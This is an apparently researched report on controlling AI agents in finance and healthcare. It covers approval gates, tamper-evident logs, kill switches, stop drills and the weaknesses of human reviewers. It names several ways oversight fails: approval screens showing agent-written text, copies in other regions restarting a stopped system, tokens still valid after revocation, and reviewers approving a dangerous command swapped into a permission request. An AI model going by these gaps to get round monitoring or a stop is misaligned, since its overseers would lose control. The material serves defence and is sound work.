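The meaning of "halt" matters to a hospital or bank because, in the theory of computation, it means that a program eventually finishes by itself, not that it stops when somebody tells it to. An invoice agent limited to 50 steps, with at most one payment per step, can make no more than 50 payments per run. Such limits are useful, and Zhou and colleagues reported that production systems already impose similar ones. But the agent could still send $48,000 to the wrong account in its first step and then halt within the 50-step limit.

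A hospital's agent might reach its limit after cancelling a patient's old prescription and before entering the new one. A bank's fraud monitor has to run all day, so the bank would restart it whenever the counter ran out. Those restarts would form a new loop that the counter doesn't limit.

The judge function offers more, because it blocks a bad output whatever the model computed. It is in effect an enforcement point, but only as good as the judge. A short program can check whether a payment has a valid approval, and the design then becomes the insurer's gate. But nobody knows how to write a judge that decides whether a patient needs a scan, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. The shrinking reward is weaker than either mechanism because it works only if the system pursues that reward, which makes it a behavioural promise.

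### What every proof takes for granted

A proof about the gate shows that no unapproved payment leaves if certain assumptions are true. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, spell these out for a system that certifies agents' actions. Some of their assumptions are cryptographic, such as that nobody can forge a signature. Others concern the deployment, such as that the record includes every effect. They give each main deployment assumption its own failure probability, so that, roughly, the chance of certifying a run that broke the rules is at most

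ε(cryptography) + ε(missing records) + ε(undeclared inputs) + ε(clock).

Good cryptography makes its term in the bound negligible, but the other terms depend on how carefully the firm runs its systems. If there is a 1% chance that some effects never reach the record, the bound can't fall below 1%.

The insurer's proof rests on five assumptions, and the insurer can test each of them.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | A test that could expose it |
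|---|---|---|
| No other route leads to the bank | Money leaves without passing the gate | Repeat the one-dollar test on every route, and the daily match with the bank's statement |
| Nobody has copied the gate's keys | Somebody else can send instructions as the gate | Replace the bank key, then watch for attempts to use the old one |
| The clocks are right | An expired approval looks valid | On a test copy, set the gate's clock back two days and present an expired approval; the gate should detect the wrong time and refuse |
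| The approver is the person named in the login | Somebody else approves as the clerk | Try to approve from a suspended account, from the agent's account, and at a clerk's unattended screen |
| The screen shows what the gate will send | The clerk approves one payment and the gate sends another | Submit a test proposal whose explanation states a different amount from its payment fields, and compare the screen with the instruction sent |

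A firm can easily overlook the assumption about the screen, because stronger signatures don't remove it. A passkey on the clerk's phone can sign the payment's fingerprint, but Kodathala and colleagues point out that the passkey doesn't display what it is signing, so the clerk sees whatever the web page shows.

In one test, 15 language models acted as approvers. They caught 30% of harmful requests when shown the agent's own description of an action, and 98% when shown text that the gateway had generated from the action itself. With the gateway's text, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Since the approvers were not people, a firm can't assume that its clerks would do as well.

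### Five tests of a working gate

A language model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so the insurer needed thousands of tests to learn much about its agent. A gate without a language model always gives the same result for the same input, stored data and order of events, so each case needs only one test, though the unusual cases are hard to produce.

Most of those cases involve something going wrong. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, who found that 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined began when software mishandled an error that was not itself fatal. Engineers can cause such errors deliberately, a practice called fault injection. Amazon ran 733 fault-injection experiments on its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale.

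1. Refusal before any side effect. A clerk rejects a test payment, and the tester looks for changes outside the gate. The bank should have no instruction, the hospital no email, and the invoice no "paid" mark. The tester repeats this with a missing approval, an expired one, and a list of approvers that the gate can't reach. The gate should fail closed each time.
2. Restart while pending. The tester cuts the power while a payment is waiting. After the restart, the payment should still be pending, with its original content and deadline. The tester then repeats the crash at every step between the approval and the bank's confirmation. The bank should never pay twice.
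3. Lost connection. The tester drops the connection just after the bank has received an instruction. The gate should look up the reference instead of sending the payment again.
4. Simultaneous decisions. One clerk approves a payment while another rejects it, or the deadline passes as a clerk clicks. The gate should record one outcome and act on that outcome only.
5. Live drill. On the real system, staff let a one-dollar proposal expire unanswered, then take the gate's database offline for a few minutes. No money should leave in either case. The right person should receive an alert, and staff should be able to pay an urgent bill by the manual route.

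Simultaneous decisions are the hardest to test by hand. Suppose the gate handles each decision in two steps. It checks whether the payment is pending, then records the outcome. If one person approves a payment while another rejects it, the four steps can occur in six orders. In two of them, one decision finishes before the other starts, and the gate works. In the other four, both checks happen before either outcome is recorded, so the gate accepts both the approval and the rejection. The time between check and record may be only milliseconds, so two testers clicking together could miss the fault for years. Brooker and Desai describe deterministic simulation, which lets a developer choose the order of events and run all six.

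Song's method gives every rule a permanent number and links each test scenario to the rules it covers. An automatic check then reports any rule without a test. The insurer should rerun the first four tests after every change to the gate and repeat the live drill perhaps every three months.

### Records that convince an auditor

An auditor who arrives a year later can't watch those tests and needs a record of what the gate did. To let the auditor check the invariant, the insurer has to keep each payment's content and fingerprint, the approval, the approver's identity and their authority when they approved it, the times of the approval and the payment, and the bank's reference. A short program can then check that every payment on the bank's statement has a valid approval that no other payment shares.

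The auditor must also be able to trust that nobody has altered the log. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A hash chain makes tampering visible by including each entry's predecessor in its fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

In a toy version, each fingerprint is the last three digits of the payment amount plus seven times the previous fingerprint, starting from zero. Suppose someone later changes the first payment in the log from $412 to $912.

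| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $412, changed to $912 | 412 | 912 |
| 2: $950 | 834 | 334 |
| 3: $137 | 975 | 475 |

The change affects every later fingerprint, so an auditor who knows only that the last one was 975 can tell that somebody has altered the log. Real systems use a much stronger fingerprint, such as SHA-256. Rhodes and Kang's prototype checks much more than the chain and still added only about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task.

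A person who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate the fingerprints from that point on. The insurer should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every day. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

An approval is stronger evidence if the auditor can verify it without trusting the insurer's software. A clerk's passkey signature allows this because anyone with the matching public key can check it. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten platforms for running agents and found that none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

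The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable enough for people to identify risks and monitor its operation. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log and leaves firms to work this out from their risk assessment. However, logs for remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified each match. For other high-risk systems, a log that doesn't name an approver could satisfy the wording of Article 12, but it couldn't support the invariant.

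American rules on electronic signatures in medicine come closer. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, such as those of drug manufacturers and clinical trials, but not the insurer's payments. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The signature must be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. This link serves the same purpose as the invariant's condition *H*(*a*) = *H*(*e*).

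Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 governs how brokerage firms preserve records. Since a 2022 amendment, a firm can keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system whose audit trail allows it to recreate the original after any change or deletion. A hash chain alone satisfies neither option, because it reveals a change but doesn't prevent it or restore the original.

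None of these records can prove that the clerk examined the invoice. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work, because many serious failures arise in how people delegate to the system and oversee it. A signature labelled "reviewed" shows only that somebody chose that label. If a clerk approved a 60-page hospital bill four seconds after opening it, the log is good evidence that the clerk didn't read it. A twenty-minute gap is much weaker evidence that the clerk did read it, since the clerk may have been away from the desk.

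## Building a kill switch for actions already under way

The insurer's gate holds large payments until a clerk approves them, but the invoice agent makes small ones by itself. Suppose a software update makes the agent start paying $200 invoices that the insurer is disputing. The gate doesn't hold payments this small, so they continue until somebody stops the agent.

A clerk can take all day to decide whether to approve a payment, because no money moves in the meantime. A kill switch has to work quickly, because the harm grows until it takes effect. Someone also has to deal with any actions left unfinished when the system stops.

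### Four delays

Once a fault begins, somebody or something has to detect it, which takes a time *t*₁. A person or an automatic rule then has to decide to stop the system (*t*₂), and the order has to reach every running copy (*t*₃, the propagation time). Finally, the in-flight actions have to finish, unless somebody can recall them. If the fault does harm at a rate *r* and the in-flight actions do further harm *F*,

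loss = *r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *F*.

If the agent pays three disputed invoices a minute, *r* is $600 a minute. Suppose staff notice after 20 minutes, spend 10 minutes finding a manager who will stop the agent, and wait 1 minute for the order to take effect. Five payments of $200 are then on their way to the bank, so the insurer loses 600 × 31 + 1,000 = $19,600. Making the switch twice as fast would save $300. Letting the clerk who noticed the fault stop the agent immediately would save $6,000.

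The insurer's promised stop time *D* covers only *t*₃, because it is measured from when somebody gives the order. In this example, the insurer could meet a one-minute *D* and still lose $18,000 before the order.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated trading software, which was not AI, sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

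Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

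Dividing the $460 million loss by the 45 minutes of bad orders gives an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a stop one minute after the orders began would have limited the loss to about $10 million and saved about $450 million. This estimate is rough because the loss continued after the orders stopped. Knight still held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. The $460 million is what it eventually lost on these positions, so the average includes harm that belongs in *F*.

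Knight was slow at every stage. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the cause while it kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and orders then activated the old function on those servers too. If they had disconnected the system first, a wrong diagnosis would only have delayed the repair.

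Knight's unexplained positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working automatic limit would have tripped almost immediately. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It paid $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on trading controls.

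### Five ways to stop an agent

The insurer can stop its agent in several ways, which differ in speed and in what they leave behind.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to stop at its next checkpoint | The program that runs the model finishes the current step, then stops | A slow step delays the stop, and a faulty program may never reach a checkpoint |
| Terminate the process | The operating system ends the program at once | A task may remain half done |
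| Revoke its credentials | Other systems refuse the agent's requests | Some systems accept a pass issued earlier until it expires |
| Block its network | No request leaves the machine | The agent can't find out whether its last request succeeded |
| Disable one function | The gate refuses payments, for example, while the agent still answers suppliers | The agent can still do harm through its other functions |

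*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a checkpoint design for a hardened version of OpenClaw, on which Metere also builds a commercial product. An operator can pause, resume or stop each agent, or stop all of them with one command. Between actions, the program around the model calls a checkpoint, which waits if the operator has paused the agent and raises an error if the operator has stopped it. If an action is waiting for approval when the operator stops the agent, the software abandons the action, and approving it later has no effect.

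Summer Yue's stop messages went to the model, whereas this order goes to the program that runs the model. The stop still depends on that program working properly. If a call to the bank hangs for ten minutes, the agent won't reach its next checkpoint during that time. Metere accepted this weakness because forcibly ending a thread can leave shared data half changed.

A network block should sit outside the agent's own process. Metere's software blocks connections from inside that process, and he warns that it misses connections made by other programs the agent may start or by code that runs below the layer he controls. He recommends adding controls in the operating system.

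Revoking an agent's credentials may not cut off its access immediately. Many systems exchange a password or key for a temporary pass, called a token, which other services accept without checking with the issuer. If tokens last an hour, a revoked agent may keep its access for up to an hour. A firm that needs a shorter *D* has to shorten the tokens' life or make the services check each request with the issuer.

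The insurer can stop payments most quickly with a stop flag in the gate, because only the gate holds the bank credential. The gate should check the flag and claim the right to send a payment in one indivisible operation.

### When cutting the power is the wrong stop

Engineers who build machines have long had to decide how to stop them. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

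- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or category 1, depending on the risks. Cutting power to a heavy saw may leave its blade spinning for some time, whereas a powered brake could stop it in seconds. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet may drop its load if the power fails.

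Terminating the agent's process immediately resembles a category 0 stop, terminating it after it finishes its current task resembles category 1, and pausing it with its work in memory resembles category 2. A pause is convenient for a routine check, but a paused agent keeps its credentials and can resume, so pausing is a poor emergency stop for an agent whose behaviour nobody understands.

Many computer systems combine a controlled stop with a deadline. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, asks a program to finish and kills it if it is still running after 30 seconds by default. The insurer can first set the stop flag, which blocks new payments, and then give the agent 30 seconds to save its notes. In that order, the grace period adds nothing to *D* for payments.

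Without such a flag, a grace period can be expensive. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 seconds would have cost about $5 million. Immediate termination is better when a few more seconds of running would do more harm than leaving the task half-finished.

### Cleaning up half-finished work

After a stop, staff have to deal with every payment that was under way. Payments waiting for a clerk can stay where they are. A clerk should check approved but unsent payments again before the restart, because the fault may have affected them. When a payment was sent but the bank hasn't confirmed it, staff can look up its reference and ask the bank to cancel it if it is still incomplete. Once a payment is complete, the insurer usually has to ask the recipient to return the money.

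Stopping a task partway through can also leave records out of date. Suppose the agent has to pay an invoice, mark it as paid and email the supplier. If the kill switch stops the agent after it pays the invoice but before it marks it as paid, a clerk who takes over by hand may pay it again. The clerk should therefore check the gate's log as well as the invoice.

A compensating action, such as a refund or a correction letter, is a new action that offsets an earlier one. It can't always restore the earlier situation, because a supplier who has read an email will still know what it said.

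Metere's software stores the inverse of each reversible action when the agent performs it, so an operator can later undo the most recent actions in reverse order. If one inverse fails, the software logs the failure and continues with the rest. This keeps one failure from blocking the whole clean-up, but it can leave records inconsistent. For instance, the software might fail to recall a payment and then delete the invoice it was for.

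By default, the stored inverses can fill up to half of the computer's memory. Beyond that limit, the software discards the oldest inverses and can no longer undo the actions they would have reversed. Terminating the whole program would probably destroy all the inverses, because they are held in memory. A firm that relies on this method should keep a copy elsewhere.

Compensating actions should also pass through the approval gate. In the earlier example, the insurer's agent had paid 93 disputed invoices by the time it stopped. A rushed clerk who recalls every payment from that half hour may also take back money that a hospital was owed.

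### Copies in other regions and AI run by a vendor

Firms often run copies of a system in several cloud regions so that the service survives the loss of one data centre. This setup can also undo a stop, because when an operator terminates one copy, the cloud software may start a replacement or another region may take over its tasks. A scheduled job may also launch a new copy later. The stop order therefore has to set the permitted number of copies to zero, freeze the queue of waiting tasks and suspend the schedule.

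The order may also fail to reach a region whose connection is down. The insurer can cover this case by making permission to act expire. A central service renews each regional gate's permission every 10 seconds, for 30 seconds at a time. After a stop order or a lost connection, the renewals end and the gate refuses new actions within 30 seconds, plus any error in its clock. But if the central service fails for more than 30 seconds, every healthy copy stops too.

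If a vendor runs the AI, the firm may have no kill switch of its own. Duffus and May (2026) point out in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that the vendor often has the power to take such a system offline, while the bank answers to its regulators. A named person inside the bank has no real authority over the system unless the contract grants it. Duffus and May recommend contract terms that require prompt notice of incidents and model changes, visibility into the model and its data, and the forwarding of complaints that suggest a problem.

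A bank can always cut the vendor's access to its systems, but that may not end the harm. For example, a debt collection agency already has customers' names and numbers, so its AI could keep sending them wrong demands. The contract should therefore let the bank order the vendor to stop, set a *D* for the vendor, and require the vendor to take part in drills.

Someone outside the hospital or bank may also switch off a vendor's AI. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) reports that members of the US Congress from both parties backed an AI Kill Switch Act introduced in July 2026. The act would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. A hospital or bank that depends on such a system would need a way to keep working without it.

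### Who may stop it, and what takes over

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals for the first half of 2026 and asked which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Reporting AI failures to regulators was chosen by 38%, and kill-switch protocols by 34%. American Banker reported the combined 72% under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, as if those banks had neither.

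The survey is evidence that many bankers feel unprepared, but it doesn't show how many banks lack a kill switch. It counted people, not banks. A banker who named kill-switch protocols may work at a bank with an untested switch, and one who named something else may work at a bank with no switch. The company that collected the responses also gains business when bankers feel unprepared.

Duffus and May give sound practical advice, though both work for Wolters Kluwer and May designs one of its compliance products. They want each high-risk system to have a named person who can take it offline, clear conditions for doing so, and someone responsible for explaining a failure to the regulator. They warn that a committee tends to stall when speed matters.

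A named owner will sometimes be asleep or on a plane, so the insurer should let any clerk on duty stop the agent and reserve the restart for a manager. Staff also need to know how sure they have to be. Let *q* be the chance that the fault is real, *w* the time needed to investigate it, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping before the investigation is better on average when

*qrw* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

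With *r* at $600 a minute, a ten-minute investigation puts $6,000 at risk. If a needless stop costs $300 in clerks' time, staff should stop the agent as soon as they think there is a 5% chance that something is wrong. If the firm punishes false alarms, staff will learn to wait for much stronger evidence.

Some faults spread too fast for a person to stop. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that an agent may take a bad action and then a thousand more in 20 seconds. He said most institutions have no trip wires that define abnormal behaviour. The insurer could stop the agent automatically if its payments in an hour reach three times the highest hourly count of the past three months. The daily limit of $25,000 on unapproved payments is another trip wire. If the disputed invoices were the day's only payments, the limit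 would trip after about 42 minutes.

Meghji worries most about a model that drifts and makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. If the bank takes three months to notice, it hardly matters whether the stop takes a second or an hour. Regular checks of past decisions would help far more than a faster switch.

When an agent is stopped, something also has to take over its work. Duffus and May argue that if managers won't disable a failing system because that would halt the business, the kill switch "exists only on paper". They suggest manual processing, simple fallback rules, a reduced service or an alternative system. The insurer has to check that its fallback can handle enough of the work. If the agent normally pays 400 invoices a day and five clerks can each pay 30, the backlog grows by 250 a day. The clerks need a rule for which invoices to pay first, such as starting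 with those from small clinics that can't wait for their money.

A full stop is not always necessary. Meghji recommends escalating in steps: slow the system down, restrict what it can do, require human approval, and only then stop it fully. The insurer could lower its approval threshold from $5,000 to zero, so that every payment needs a clerk's approval while the agent keeps preparing payments. This works only if the gate is sound and the clerks can handle the extra reviews.

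In finance, one firm's stop can affect many others. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of people from banks, technology companies and universities, where some members asked whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions. For example, shutting off a system might also impede payments across the financial system. The members were not speaking for the Bank, and the minutes describe no actual case.

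Switching off a system that screens payments for fraud could plausibly cause harm. If the bank then holds every unscreened payment, it may delay wages and rent, and if it releases them all, it lets fraudulent payments through. It would do less harm by using a small set of fixed rules to release ordinary payments to known recipients and hold the rest. Members also noted that AI agents may leave people less time to decide, which makes kill switches and circuit breakers (automatic halts at a preset limit) harder to use well.

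### Britain's proposed power to shut down data centres

Some British politicians want the government to have its own kill switch. The Labour MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons in June 2026 that no such power existed (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His proposed amendment to a cyber security bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers acquire the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or AI systems it runs.

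A minister could use the power only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would need equipment to carry out the order, secure channels to receive it and regular emergency exercises. They would also have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming operations.

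IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), adds that the government's opposition makes the power unlikely to become law.

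The government's objection is the same problem as copies in other regions, but on a national scale. It is strongest when attackers run the model from abroad, and weaker when the harmful system runs in a British data centre, because shutting that centre down would at least stop the copy there.

The government has proposed narrower powers in the same bill. Amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers order certain providers of essential services to stop using or disable a vendor's product if it threatened national security. The order would go to the vendor's customers, and the data centre could keep running. On 19 October the government tabled another amendment, on learning from cyber incidents involving AI and preventing repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports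 that regulations will follow.

### A stop drill

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch a bank hasn't tested in production "isn't a control". The insurer can test its own kill switch without warning the staff on duty. A tester makes the live agent pay a series of one-cent invoices from a test supplier at a known rate.

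| What to time | What to record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| First bad payment to first alert | Who or what noticed, and how many payments had left | The tester has to tell the staff |
| Alert to stop order | Who gave the order, and whom they consulted | Nobody on duty has the authority or can find the switch |
| Stop order to last new payment | The time of the last payment from each copy | A payment begins after *D*, or a stopped copy restarts |
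| Stop order to a known outcome for every in-flight payment | Each payment's reference and outcome | Staff can't trace a payment |
| Stop order to first invoice paid by hand | The backlog at the end of the day | An urgent invoice misses its due date |

The insurer should compare the slowest result, not the average, with *D*, because *D* is a promise about every stop. It should also vary the conditions, for example by holding a drill at night, with one region disconnected, or while the agent is halfway through a task. If a vendor runs part of the system, the drill should include the vendor's switch.

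Even monthly drills provide limited evidence. Twelve drills without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, by the same calculation as for the agent's test record. Software can build up a longer record by testing the propagation time every night on a separate copy of the system, but it can't test whether a tired clerk will use the switch.

The drill should include restarting the agent, because a restart can release work that the stop held back. If 40 bad payments are still in the queue, the agent may send them as soon as the manager clears the stop flag. The tester should leave a few one-cent payments in the queue and check that the agent sends each one only after somebody has reviewed it.

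## Making the human review more than a signature

Even when the gate and the kill switch both work perfectly, the reviewer can approve wrong letters. How many the reviewer catches depends partly on simple arithmetic.

### Forty-three seconds a letter

Suppose the insurer's AI system now drafts 500 denial letters a day, and a physician needs six minutes to check one against the patient's record. Checking all of them takes 50 hours. One physician with six hours a day for this work has about 43 seconds per letter.

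Suppose also that 4% of the letters are wrong, which is 20 a day, and that the hurried physician still catches 60% of them. Eight wrong letters would then go out each day. Experiments on people who review AI output suggest that 60% may be too high. The insurer would need nine physicians to give every letter six minutes.

### Experts who see a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results.

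| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This measures expert judgement directly, although the AI system was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. Experience helped more in a smaller 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Its nine readers looked at scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

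Advice from a language model can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had altered the recommendations in three cases to contain serious errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

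The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than that, because the score averages all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

There is less evidence from ordinary practice, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's material with notes by physicians who hadn't, and found them almost indistinguishable. This suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's material wholesale. But the trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

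In all of these studies the experts made their own diagnosis. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that is closer to an approval gate. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

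The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these approval requests with an automated check. The test measures how people approve an agent's actions, but it only suggests how a bank clerk or physician would behave.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

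People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another with the same design but photographs of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

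Their follow-up study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers. It found the same pattern, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

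So an insurer can't assume that adding a physician makes decisions more accurate. If the AI system is better than the physician at a certain kind of case, a physician who overrules it freely may add more errors than they remove. But average accuracy is a poor guide to rare, serious errors, and a firm may reasonably accept a somewhat lower average to stop them.

How the person and the AI interact may matter too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,621 people, some of whom received an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. In a second dataset, 667 people could discuss maths, physics and moral reasoning questions with a language model, and they improved even on questions the model couldn't answer alone. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so the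 comparison doesn't prove that conversation made the difference. But most approval screens offer only one-way advice, and an insurer could cheaply test a screen that lets the physician ask questions.

### Skills that may fade

A reviewer who always works with AI may also become worse at the underlying task. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% when they worked without the AI. With the AI, it was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

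The study doesn't establish that AI caused the drop. It was observational, and the patients in the before and after groups differed in sex and use of sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but Zhou notes that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per patient didn't change significantly.

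The study measured unaided work, not the review of AI output. If the effect is real, it would still weaken an approval gate, because a physician who can no longer judge a case alone has little to compare the AI's answer with. It would also weaken the manual fallback after a stop. The insurer could guard against both by having each physician decide a few cases a week without AI.

### Ability to judge and readiness to reject

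Two physicians who both catch 60% of the wrong letters may differ greatly in skill, because one of them may also be rejecting far more correct letters. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to analyse how people detect wrong outputs. The theory measures a person's ability to tell two things apart separately from their readiness to raise an alarm.

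In the simplest version, each letter gives the physician an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 for correct letters and one centred on *d*′ for wrong letters, both with a standard deviation of 1. The physician rejects every letter whose impression exceeds a threshold τ. The catch rate *c* and the share of correct letters rejected, *f*, are then

*c* = 1 − Φ(τ − *d*′) and *f* = 1 − Φ(τ),

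where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. It follows that *d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* is the inverse of Φ. The number *d*′ measures ability, and τ measures reluctance to reject.

A physician who catches 60% of wrong letters and rejects 5% of correct ones has a *d*′ of about 1.9. A colleague who also catches 60% but rejects 20% of correct letters has a *d*′ of about 1.1, and is much worse at telling wrong letters from correct ones.

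A manager who tells the better physician to "be stricter" changes only τ. If τ falls from 1.64 to 1, the physician catches 82% of wrong letters but rejects 16% of correct ones. On an ordinary day, the physician then stops 16 wrong letters instead of 12, and rejects 76 correct letters instead of 24. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct letters, the insurer has to raise *d*′, for instance by giving the physician more time or better information.

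### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The physician's job becomes harder as the AI system improves. Throughout the table, the physician catches 60% of wrong letters and rejects 5% of correct ones. Only the number of wrong letters among the 500 changes.

| Share of letters that are wrong | Wrong letters caught a day | Correct letters rejected a day | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
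| 20% | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 4% | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| 1% | 3 | 25 | 11% |
| 0.2% | 0.6 | 25 | 2% |

When 1% of letters are wrong, a physician who rejects a letter will be mistaken about nine times out of ten. After that experience, the physician will probably start approving the software's letters even when in doubt.

Even a perfectly rational physician would do so. Let *p* be the share of wrong letters, and let β be (1 − *p*)/*p* times the cost of a needless rejection divided by the cost of a missed error. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

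τ = *d*′/2 + ln(β)/*d*′.

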